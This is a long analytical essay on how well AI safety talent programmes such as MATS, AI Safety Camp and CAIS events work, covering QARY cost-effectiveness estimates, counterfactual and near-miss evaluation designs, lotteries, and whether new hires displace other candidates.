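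Such small effects can still be more cost-effective than direct funding because they cost so little to produce. The scientist grant costs about 33,000 times as much per person as the social. It changes research relevance by about 200 times as much, for a researcher ten times as able. These two factors give the grant a 2,000-fold advantage per person, which still leaves the social about 17 times as cost-effective. The average attendee also counts as about 2.2 scientists because some attendees are professors, and the effect on attendees' research lasts about five times as long after discounting. Together, these factors make the social nearly 190 times as cost-effective, close to the ratio of about 170 in the published results (29,000 for the social against 170 for the grant).

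The cost is low partly because of which expenses are counted, as it was for AI Safety Camp. The scientist grant has to cover a full salary, whereas the social costs $15 per attendee and somebody else pays the attendee's salary for the rest of their career. The same applies to the student programmes.

Funders also cannot get 29,000 QARYs per $1 million at scale. The actual social produced an estimated 150 QARYs for $5,200. Spending $1 million on socials of that cost would take about 190 events, and the number of machine-learning researchers to invite is limited. The modellers say that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and that a funder with a large budget would want to run several kinds of programme. However, they fitted the curves relating budget to attendance very informally, and they advise scepticism about results for any budget other than the actual one.

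Two hypothetical variants better show what design changes could achieve. A workshop with $75,000 less in award money would cost $35,000 and produce 250 QARYs instead of 360. Its average would rise to 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, but the $75,000 in awards would have produced the other 110 QARYs, at a rate of about 1,500 per $1 million. That rate is far below the workshop's average but still nearly nine times the rate for the scientist grant. By the model's estimates, cutting the awards therefore makes sense only if the money goes to something better than a direct grant.

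The other variant is a contest on "power aversion" (roughly, getting AI systems not to seek power), which the modellers consider 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It offers $15,000 less in award money than the Trojan Detection Challenge and shifts the same 2% of research to the new topic. The benefit rises from 26 QARYs to 490, or 9,900 per $1 million, entirely because the modellers judge the topic to be more relevant.

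### Where the inputs came from

Budgets are the most certain inputs, because the organisers knew roughly what they had spent. Attendance is less certain. For the social, the modellers estimated very roughly how many people stayed for more than five minutes. The discount rate and the weights for roles and topics reflect the Center for AI Safety's views, informed by its staff and by practitioners. The modellers say that most of the assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to be consistent with each other.

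The least satisfactory input may be the estimate of how each programme changes participants' research topics. The modellers asked people with direct experience of each programme which topics participants worked on before and after it, then combined the answers with the Center's own ratings of those topics. Practitioners can hardly know what participants would have studied without the programme, even if they know who attended. Some also had a stake in the answer, since the Center was evaluating its own events, although its summer course still came out near the bottom. The professional evaluation acknowledges that the method is not robust enough for such an important input, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

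Readers focused on the social event. One ran the code and found that the model assigns each attendee about 0.5 QARYs, or six months of full-time research by an average scientist. The reader found this surprisingly high for an evening event and asked whether an especially valuable collaboration had begun there. The code appeared to give 103 people a gain of 0.2 each and divide the total among 400 attendees, although simulated attendance averaged about 312. That mismatch could change the result by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the gain itself.

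The 0.5 follows from the published stages. The average attendee counts for about 2.2 scientists, the relevance of their research rises by about 0.05, and the discounted value of a career is a little over four years. Their product is just under 0.5.

An average gain of 0.05 is hard to believe if it means half a year of extra research from everyone who stayed for five minutes. But the same average would result if one attendee in 200 moved permanently from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10, and nobody else changed anything. Among roughly 300 attendees, that is one or two people, which seems possible. The whole estimate then depends on whether one or two people changed direction because of the social. Even a careful survey would struggle to distinguish one such person from none, and if there were none, the gain would be zero.

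Another reader asked where the numbers of "conversions" at the social and the workshop came from. A modeller explained the survey of practitioners, agreed that it was "far from a perfect process", and said that future work should survey participants before and after each event. The modeller also argued that the ranking of the three programmes doesn't depend much on these numbers. The assumed effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about 2, compared with about 20 for cost per participant and 7 for scientist-equivalence.

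The reader wasn't persuaded and replied that the ranking would change if workshops really produced 100 times as many conversions as socials. This seems right. The effects are similar because practitioners guessed that they were, so their similarity isn't evidence that the guesses are harmless. The modeller's defence also applies only to comparisons among the three events. Whether any of them is more cost-effective than paying a scientist depends on the size of the effect. A social with a hundredth of the assumed effect would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, not far above the scientist grant.

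Well after publication, someone else asked how the modellers had chosen the weights for roles and ability, and which inputs were the Center's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. One reply elsewhere in the discussion defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students by citing how selective scientist posts are and, in passing, citation counts. Labelling each input as a measurement, a practitioner's guess or the Center's opinion would have answered much of this. Readers could then have replaced the Center's opinions with their own while keeping the measurements.

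### AI Safety Camp in QARYs

All of these figures date from July 2023, when some of the programmes were already changing. The Center for AI Safety had replaced MLSS with another course that it expected to be more cost-effective. In April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism still linked to the student evaluation in a post seeking a co-founder for a spin-off to support AI safety groups. It is unclear whether the Center for AI Safety changed its own spending because of the results or still relies on the approach, and a reader has asked the modellers both questions.

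The most informative later use of the unit is a short calculation about AI Safety Camp. A reader of Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* pointed its lead assessor, Holton, to the models and asked how the camp compared. Holton replied with the 333 QARYs per $1 million quoted earlier, based on $30,000 per new researcher and 10 quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of research from each. He thought this was similar to the estimate for MLSS.

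Holton's figure of 333 for the camp is about 17 times the 19 for MLSS. It is close to the 340 for Undergraduate Stipends, but only by coincidence. The modellers reached 340 after a sevenfold increase for ability and relevance and a fiftyfold cut for productivity, staying in AI and time discount. Holton's figure includes no such increase and no real discount.

A reply to Holton pointed out that many of the camp's recruits become engineers, who count as 0.1 of a scientist in the models. It also noted that nobody can do 10 discounted years of research at a 20% discount rate, because even an endless career starting today adds up to only 5 discounted years. Holton accepted both points. He reduced the 10 years to 4.5, assumed after glancing at the participants' jobs that half became scientists, and ignored the engineers. He added that a three-year delay before recruits begin research would halve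 the result again. The table follows his corrections and also applies them to the lower headline cost.

| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million at $30,000 per new researcher | QARYs per $1 million at $12,000 per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Every recruit is worth a full scientist for 10 years | 333 | 833 |
| 20% annual discount | 150 | 375 |
| Only half become scientists | 75 | 188 |
| Research starts after three years | 38 | 96 |

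Leaving out the engineers makes little difference, since counting them at 0.1 would raise the 75 to about 83. New researchers work below their peak productivity and some will leave AI, so the last row is still somewhat too favourable.

The relevance of the research topics could easily change the estimate more than all of these corrections. Holton's calculation treats every recruit as an average researcher working on a topic no more relevant than adversarial robustness. If the Center rated the camp's topics as highly as trojans, the estimate would rise from 38 to 380.

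Comparing the camp's figure with the Center's other results is therefore risky. The camp produces an estimated 38 QARYs per $1 million, less than a quarter of the scientist grant's 170. But the grant's figure assumes a researcher with ten times the average ability working on a topic with ten times the standard relevance, and the camp's assumes neither. If the grant paid for an average scientist to work on adversarial robustness, it would produce 0.84 QARYs for $500,000, or 1.7 per $1 million, and the camp would look more than 20 times as cost-effective.

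## What participants would have done anyway

Every estimate so far subtracts what would have happened without the programme, but nobody has measured this for any of them. Holton and Yagudin inferred it from career histories, and the Center for AI Safety relied on practitioners' guesses. Funders of academic science have had the same problem for much longer, and their partial solution is to look at what happened to the people they nearly funded.

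### Selection and effect

Alumni may do well because the programme changed what they did (an effect) or because it picked people who would have done well anyway (selection). A placement rate, the share of alumni who go on to work in the field, does not separate the two.

Suppose a fellowship admits 50 of its 1,000 applicants, and 45 of the 50 are working in AI safety eighteen months later. The organisers can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 90%. But suppose 45 of the next 50 applicants, whom they narrowly turned down, are working in AI safety too. If the two groups were equally promising, the fellowship had no effect on how many people entered the field. If it cost $2 million, that would be about $44,000 per placement, with no additional researchers. A course with a placement rate of 20% would have had a larger effect if only 5% of similar people would have entered the field without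 it, because it would have raised the share entering by 15 percentage points.

LASR Labs, a London research programme, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That could reflect a large effect of the programme, strong selection of people who were already likely to enter the field, or some of each.

MATS is certainly selective. Ryan Kidd says it deliberately picks the best applicants and gives them everything they need to succeed. He argues that they presumably had no better option, because a full-time offer from a leading safety organisation would have brought more money and prestige. This is decent evidence that the fellowship was their best option at the time. But without it, some might still have reached the same job a year later by another route.

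At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked participants what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. More than a third expected to be doing independent alignment research anyway (24% without a mentor and 13% with one). Alignment research is about getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Another 21% expected to be doing other work at a technology company, and 13% expected to be taking classes. Asking at the start avoids the distortions of hindsight, but the answers cover only one winter, and some of those taking classes may also have been on their way into the field.

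### What programmes publish about their effects

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes publish about their own impact. They included MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows programme. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. The specialist used AI to find and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

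| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomised trial | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discusses the counterfactual relies on its own participants' answers about it. The zero in the first row is hard to excuse on grounds of cost, because the auditor found that all 17 programmes turn away most applicants, score them numerically and have their contact details. The biggest alumni dataset in the field covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, but it can't show what would have happened without a fellowship, because everyone in it took part in one.

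The 17 entries aren't entirely separate, since three of them are Kairos and two programmes it runs, SPAR and the Pathfinder Fellowship. ML4Good was not on the list, but the audit prompted it to publish the impact assessment described earlier.

The audit also covers only public evidence. Kidd says the foundation Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS several times in great detail without publishing the results, and he expects it did the same for its other large grantees. He thinks this work could be better than an independent analysis, because the foundation employs many of the people who understand AI safety well enough to judge a programme's results. Critics replied that a grantmaker's job is to choose among the grants on offer, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Outsiders also can't check even an excellent analysis if it is unpublished, and other programmes can't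 learn from it.

The auditor noticed that the organisations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, published Arb's assessment in full. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. However, BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 course was far more informative, and MATS, which Kidd describes as the best funded of the group, publishes a lot. Kidd suspects that the camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, whereas better-funded programmes had less reason to. If so, the difference comes from what funders ask for, and funders could ask for more.

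### The MATS alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 alumni (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways of keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Together these make 78%. The rate for all alumni would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were in the field, and 90% if all of them were. MATS's more recent figure of 75% for its pre-2026 alumni suggests that non-response didn't distort the result badly.

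The survey came closest to measuring what participants would have done anyway when it asked about publications. During or since the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. MATS reports that 78% of these said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

Pooling the "probably" and "possibly" answers makes the result very hard to use. Suppose "probably" means an 80% chance that MATS caused a publication and "possibly" means a 20% chance. If 68 of 100 people chose "probably" and 10 chose "possibly", MATS caused about 56 publications. If those numbers were swapped, it caused about 22. Causing a forum post is also a much smaller achievement than helping someone who would not otherwise have become a researcher to become one.

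Some of the written answers are more informative because they describe what changed. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If he is right, that outcome could matter more than most of the others combined. Another respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but wasn't sure the change was for the better. A third found the experience slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in the field.

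In the survey, 30% of respondents also said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought this might be the most significant finding in the report, since people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field by themselves. That is plausible, but these respondents would still have received mentors, housing and an office, and 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value. Their answers are good evidence that they didn't need the stipend to join, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the programme made no difference.

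When alumni were asked an earlier version of the same question, 35% said they would have come for free. In response, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, which let it accept about 18 more people. It acknowledged that alumni were answering in hindsight, and that the survey missed anyone who hadn't come because the stipend was too low.

A later follow-up covers the 36 people who stayed on for an extension from April to July 2024. About five months afterwards, MATS found that 75% had published results as a paper, a forum post or code. Selection is an even bigger problem here, because MATS had chosen these people twice, first for the fellowship and then for the extension. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

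### How regression discontinuity works

A regression discontinuity study compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Someone who scored 71 when the cutoff was 70 is probably much like someone who scored 69, but only the first was admitted. If the two groups' later careers differ sharply, the programme is the likely reason.

The evaluator first chooses which outcome to measure. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. The evaluator then takes the scores from a past round and looks up what each applicant went on to do. Much of this is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study needn't depend on survey replies. Here are some invented results for a fellowship with a cutoff score of 70.

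| Application score | Admitted | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | No | 30% |
| 65–70 | No | 35% |
| 70–75 | Yes | 55% |
| 75–80 | Yes | 60% |

Comparing the two middle rows gives a difference of 20 percentage points. Part of that is selection, because people with higher scores do better on both sides of the cutoff, by about one percentage point for each point of score. The evaluator therefore fits a line to each side and extends both to exactly 70. The line for rejected applicants reaches 37.5% there and the line for admitted applicants starts at 52.5%. The jump of 15 points is the estimated effect. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

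share in the field = a + b × (score − cutoff) + effect × admitted

Here a is the share expected at the cutoff without the programme (37.5%), b is the gain per point of score, and "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. Real studies usually estimate b separately on each side of the cutoff and give most weight to people near it.

The method assumes that, without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score. It fails if organisers raise favoured applicants' scores to get them past the cutoff, or if something else also changes at the cutoff. The scores don't need to be very accurate, and some noise in them helps, because chance then decides which applicants near the cutoff fall above or below it.

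Many programmes have no clean cutoff. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, and in winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. A "fuzzy" version of the design can deal with this if a higher score makes admission much more likely. For example, if crossing some threshold raises the chance of taking part by 60 percentage points and the chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points, the estimated effect of taking part is 25 percentage points (15 ÷ 0.6). ML4Good sometimes sets an absolute standard and adjusts the cohort size to fit, but this is less of a problem because its fifteenth and sixteenth applicants are still likely to be similar.

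People applied to get a place, so a programme that wants to study their careers should obtain fresh consent or document a legitimate interest, and it should not report individual results. It should also publish its outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the careers. Otherwise it could run the study privately and release it only if the results were flattering. Someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted should classify the careers.

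### What near-miss studies found in science

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this design to early-career grants in the Netherlands, using all the review scores and funding decisions. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) Over the following eight years, people just above the funding threshold accumulated more than twice as much research money as people just below it. *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a press release about the study, reports that winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were 50% more likely to be professors by 2018 than near-winners. This difference is relative, so it could mean 30% against 20%, or 60% against 40%.

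*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a later review, attributes this gap both to winners having more resources for further applications and to losers no longer competing. Thijs Bol suggested that funders contact applicants who narrowly missed out and encourage them to apply again. An AI safety fellowship could do the same by email.

A later team repeated the analysis on 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant later won a more senior one, compared with 15% of those who did not. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. The team estimated a causal effect of about 3 percentage points, compared with a raw difference of 11, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from selection. The 3-point estimate is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the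 time if the grants had no effect.

Selection doesn't always inflate results this much. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers every application for a postdoctoral training grant from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. These grants are perhaps the closest equivalent to a research fellowship. A grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Ordinary regression on the whole sample and regression discontinuity gave about the same estimate.

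The results for established researchers were less encouraging. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) estimated in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* that a standard research grant worth roughly $1.7 million also produced only about one more publication, an increase of 7%. In the working-paper version, they suggest that researchers who lose one grant find another source of money.

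The same thing could easily happen in AI safety, where someone whom MATS turns down can apply to around 20 other research fellowships. A near-miss study would then measure what MATS adds given that the others exist. That is the right estimate for a funder deciding only whether to support MATS, but adding up the equivalent estimates for every fellowship would understate their combined effect.

Studies that measure other outcomes give mixed results. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early-career grants in the UK increased later research income but made no other difference to academic output overall, although women who won grants improved their citations and influence. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners' output in Russia grew no more than that of rejected applicants. In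 several similar studies, the apparent benefit came from already productive scientists maturing. The same effect would mislead any talent programme that only compared its participants before and after.

Evaluators also need to follow all the rejected applicants, including those who leave the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that narrowly rejected applicants who later reapplied had more citations than narrow winners, and raised the possibility that an early failure makes scientists better. The team that replicated the Dutch study found the same pattern but thought selection was the likelier explanation, because rejected applicants with few citations tended not to reapply. A fellowship that traced only the rejected applicants still working in AI safety would be comparing its fellows with a similarly selected group, and would probably underestimate its effect.

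These figures don't transfer directly to AI safety. A science grant mostly pays people to continue in a career they have already chosen, while a fellowship may introduce someone to a new field and to the people who hire in it, so its effect could well be larger. Professorships and grants are also limited in number, so a winner may gain at a loser's expense. A near-miss study can't show whether the same is true of AI safety jobs.

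### Objections from programmes

Most cohorts are too small to study alone. ARENA takes about 30 people and LASR Labs 12 to 16. Suppose a programme compares 50 admitted applicants with 50 near misses, about half of whom end up in the field anyway. The comparison would reliably detect only an effect of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 390 people on each side, and a full regression discontinuity study would need more, because it mostly uses people near the cutoff. The replication of the Dutch study had 40,369 applicants for its main comparison but only 1,699 close to the cutoff.

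The auditor's solution was to pool data from several programmes, although this reveals less about each one. Larger programmes could also combine their own cohorts. A statistically insignificant result from a small study doesn't show that a programme failed, but the study can still rule out claims of very large effects, even when the range of plausible effects is wide. For example, if 45 of 50 fellows and 43 of 50 near misses are in the field, the fellowship is very unlikely to have caused most of its placements.

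An organiser with experience at ML4Good said that a bootcamp may admit 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study of the cutoff would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth and would miss the effect on the top three. Suppose a fellowship gives three of its 60 participants ten extra years of research each and the other 57 a tenth of a year each. The average gain is about 0.6 years, but a study at the cutoff would find a gain of 0.1 years.

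The auditor replied that the top applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the least difference to them and the most to applicants at the margin. This is plausible but no better supported than the organiser's view. A near-miss study can't settle the disagreement. A funder can use one to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it is much less informative about whether to fund the first 60.

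For MATS, the main obstacle is its mentors. They are volunteers, and Kidd regards them as the programme's most important clients. He says they only want to work with the best. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would be taken from their own projects. Kidd worries that admitting slightly weaker fellows would waste this time and put mentors off. This is a serious concern for any experiment that changes who gets in, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, because no mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't choose.

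Kidd also argues that there is no time, because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and says that MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Critics with a background in global health thought that measuring career progress properly might take three to five years. Others consider it obvious that the programmes work and would spend the money on improving them.

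But past cohorts can be studied without further waiting. MATS turned down more than 360 people for winter 2023–24, and they have since had nearly three years to find another route into the field. Short timelines also make it worse to keep funding the wrong programme. If the relevant money will all be spent within a few years, a rough answer in two months is more useful than a precise one in 2030.

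The last objection is Kidd's earlier point that bringing people into the field sooner is valuable even if they would have entered it eventually. In MATS's alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Time to a first job is easy to observe, so an evaluator can compare it between admitted applicants and those who narrowly missed admission.

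A single follow-up date could be very misleading, however. If 60% of admitted applicants and 40% of near misses were in the field after eighteen months, but both groups reached 70% after three years, the programme would appear to have a 20-point effect at the first date and none at the second. Counting the months each person has worked in the field avoids this problem. Under the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate, starting a long career a year sooner adds about a fifth of its value, so bringing forward five such careers by a year is worth about as much as creating one new researcher. Faster entry can therefore justify a programme, but only if the organisers show how much sooner participants entered the field.

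### Admission by lottery

A lottery would give stronger evidence than a cutoff. Organisers could admit the clear favourites as usual, then fill the remaining places at random from a larger group of applicants they can't confidently rank. Only chance would determine who in that group got a place, so evaluators could compare those admitted with those rejected without fitting lines to application scores.

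Several people debated this idea in response to the audit. One proposed that MATS select at random among its best applicants for a single round, and also suggested assigning people at random to one programme or another to compare the two directly, but admitted that a lottery could be very hard on someone at a critical point in their career. Another replied that when there are about twice as many good candidates as places, the order of the top applicants is probably mostly noise. If so, ranking them also leaves a lot to luck, and with a lottery this is at least explicit. Organisers could explain the rules in advance and give those who lost a certificate to show that they had qualified.

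Kidd doubted the results would change many decisions, partly because he thinks most alternatives to fellowships already have about as much money as they can use. The lottery's proponent thought MATS would mainly learn how to improve. It might find, for example, that the programme gets people more jobs but not better ones, or that it keeps people from working to make AI more capable.

The mentors' objection applies fully to a lottery across the whole applicant pool. It is much weaker if each mentor first names more acceptable candidates than there are places, and only those candidates enter the draw. That version would also be slow. If MATS ran three cohorts a year and filled 20 places in each by drawing from 40 near-equal applicants, it would have 60 winners and 60 losers after a year, enough to detect an effect of about 26 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point effect would require about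 390 people in each group, which would take more than six years. Seven programmes of that size running the same lottery could reach that number in one year.

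## Whether one more person adds research

A placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have entered it without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Near-miss studies and alumni surveys can help test the first condition but not the second. If a strong runner-up would have taken the job, the newcomer has displaced that person, and the programme has changed who does the research without adding much to it. None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit has published evidence on displacement.

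Ignoring the research that the next-best candidate would have done can inflate an estimate severalfold. The corrected figure of about 38 QARYs per $1 million for AI Safety Camp counts all of the recruits' research as additional. If every recruit took a post whose next-best candidate would have done 80% as much research, the camp would have added about 8 QARYs per $1 million.

### Contested posts

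Suppose 100 people apply for one research post, and their potential output is normally distributed with a mean of one QARY a year and a standard deviation of 0.25. On average, the best applicant would produce 1.63 QARYs a year and the second-best 1.54. A fellowship that brought in the best applicant would therefore add only 0.09 QARYs a year, because the second-best would otherwise have taken the post. An estimate that ignored this displacement would put the gain at 1.63.

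The gain shrinks as more people apply, because the runner-up gets closer to the winner. In a spreadsheet model from *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the gap levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. In the same model, however, the gap grows with more applicants if ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people are unremarkable and a few are far better, as with incomes. A bigger pool contains more people close to the top, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the second effect is larger when abilities vary enough.

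The table shows the average gap between the best and second-best applicant, in QARYs a year, for three invented distributions. The average applicant is worth one QARY a year in all three.

| Applicants | Normal, standard deviation 0.25 | Exponential | Power law with a heavy tail (Pareto, shape 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

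So a large number of applicants for a post doesn't prove that the person who gets it is replaceable. Nobody knows which column describes AI safety research. 80,000 Hours suspected that the best academic researchers differ a lot, but warned that measures such as citations probably overstate the differences. It also pointed out that applicants are not a random sample, since very weak candidates rarely apply and very strong ones look for more senior posts.

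Employers' impressions of the gap between their first and second choices vary. The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't remember a case in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The best often seemed perhaps twice as impactful, and the gap was sometimes large enough that the organisation left the post empty. Survey data from the effective altruism movement suggest a drop of about a third of the post's value from first to second choice, which one sceptic thought much too high, especially for junior posts. Employers can't check their impressions because they never see the rejected candidate do the job. When 80,000 Hours added errors of judgement to its model, with assessments typically between 0.4 and 2.2 times a candidate's true productivity, the gaps shrank.

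When an employer has several posts to fill, the last person hired is also much like the first person rejected. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. But if the best of ten hires had never applied, the eleventh applicant would have been hired, so a programme that supplied the best hire added the much larger gap between the first and eleventh applicants.

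A 2025 essay on mid-career moves into AI safety applies this reasoning to the whole field. Its model has a fixed number of posts, and employers can see exactly how good everyone is and hire the best. One more applicant adds whatever he or she is expected to add to the combined output of those hired. Dividing that by the applicant's chance of being hired gives the gain per successful hire:

gain per hire = value of one more applicant ÷ chance that the applicant gets a post

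With 20 posts, 1,000 applicants and the exponential distribution above, each applicant has a 2% chance of being hired and adds 0.02 QARYs a year on average, so the gain per hire is one QARY a year. The average hire produces about 4.9 QARYs a year and displaces someone who would have produced about 3.9. Counting the hire's whole output would overstate the gain almost fivefold. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the gain per hire grows as competition for posts increases.

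The essay also counts what unsuccessful applicants give up, such as donations they would have made from their old salaries. In its example of a senior software engineer, it would be best for the field if people stopped applying once one more applicant adds less than $18,000 of impact, but one more attempt costs the engineer only $690. In one version with a heavy-tailed distribution, the total benefit peaks at about 11,600 applicants, but people have reason to keep joining until there are over 178,000. Those totals depend on the distribution, which the essay describes as unmeasured. Students have less to give up, so their costs are lower.

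However, 80,000 Hours noted that a runner-up is free to do something else useful. Suppose the runner-up in the first example, worth 1.54, takes a post at another lab that would otherwise have gone to someone worth 1.2, who leaves the field. The original hire has then added 0.43 QARYs a year to the field, nearly five times the gap between the top two applicants. If the number of posts is fixed, the newcomer should be compared with whoever ends up without a post.

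### What the field lacks

In practice, the number of posts varies with funding and with how many people can supervise and manage researchers, and there is little agreement about which of these limits the field.

Few sources from 2025 or 2026 describe a general shortage of junior AI safety researchers. Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and concluded that the supply of young researchers is strong. Yet she also reports, from her then-unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and still leave places unfilled. Either few applicants are good enough or the selection process misses many who are. Żurek worries that the process misses good applicants, since even the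 best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

The evidence for a shortage of supervisors comes mainly from the 23 interviews by MATS. Even where money was available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered. If a research lead can supervise four people, a fifth can join only when somebody leaves, however good the fifth is. The interviewees still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. MATS describes the interviews as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

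Żurek agrees about supervisors, but her review draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. She warns that she relied heavily on a few prolific sources, particularly Ryan Kidd and MATS, and that she had been around the field for only four months. Perhaps most usefully, she adds that research managers are especially hard to find and don't need to be great researchers themselves. If she is right, some people now training for research posts would add more research as managers.

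Operations staff can have a similar effect. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to grow, so filling that post could allow it to hire several researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programmes lead to only 5 to 10 hires of field-building generalists a year. Żurek suspects that leaders are scarce too, but found no systematic data on them.

Some evidence also suggests that jobs are scarce. A few large organisations told MATS that they could have taken on more people if not for internal limits on headcount. Available money may also fail to reach people who could use it. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and are too busy to pursue every promising opportunity.

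Another set of interviews, with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, suggests that employers' caution is part of the problem. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Interviewees described posts that stayed open for months, and employers who preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. Leaving posts empty could be a serious mistake, but one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so they are probably more frustrated than average.

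Hiring records could settle much of this, because each explanation predicts different results. The specialist behind the audit suggested recording, for each role, how long vacancies last, how often employers re-advertise them and how many people apply per hire, and asking managers why searches failed.

| What is scarce | What the records should show | What one more junior researcher adds |
|---|---|---|
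| Junior researchers | Junior posts stay open because few applicants are qualified | Nearly a full researcher |
| Supervisors | Junior posts have many qualified applicants, but searches for research leads fail | Little, unless the person can work unsupervised |
| Managers and operations staff | Research posts fill quickly and other posts stay open | Little until someone fills the other posts |
| Money or headcount | Qualified applicants and supervisors with spare time, but few vacancies | The difference between that person and whoever would otherwise have had a post |

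The answer may differ between technical and policy work. Żurek found almost no public information about what policy organisations need.

A programme could also ask each employer who hires one of its alumni what they would have done if that person had not applied. Suppose it does this for 20 hires. Twelve employers would have taken a runner-up who was 90% as good, five would have needed four more months to find someone equally good, and three would not have filled the post. The 20 hires would then add just under six researcher-years in the first year. Employers might overrate the person they chose, but they know who else was on the shortlist. 80,000 Hours has published similar evidence, reporting 15 headhunting cases in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

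### Screening and new organisations

Programmes can help even when their alumni displace equally good people, for example by screening candidates. Employers told MATS that having worked with someone, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, was better evidence than interviews, credentials or publications. A fellowship gives employers months of that evidence. Hiring from a short list of fellows also saves time for both the employer and potential applicants. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, they spend 2,000 hours in total.

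Some of that effort has only moved, though. If the 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 also spent four hours each (an invented figure), they used 8,800 hours, or about 73 for each of the 120 offers. If screening is the main benefit, there may be more efficient ways to do it. Some organisations suggested a four-week work trial to MATS, which could assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted longer observation, because three months was often too short to tell who could work independently.

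Screening can also make displacement worse. If employers trust a fellowship's name, its alumni will get jobs that equally good outsiders would have won, and its placement rate will rise without any gain in research. To measure the real benefit, an evaluator would need to know whether employers made better hires or filled jobs sooner, and how much they would have spent to find the same person themselves.

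A stronger reply to the worry about displacement is that some alumni start organisations, which creates new posts. According to MATS figures cited by Żurek, 10% of its alumni have done so. One founder who creates ten lasting research posts could outweigh many alumni who took jobs that someone else would have filled.

But a new organisation needs money and staff, and both may come from elsewhere in the field. If it creates ten posts but its funders would otherwise have paid for eight at other organisations, it has added only two. It may also fail. Żurek guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few make a real difference, though she stresses that she has no solid data.

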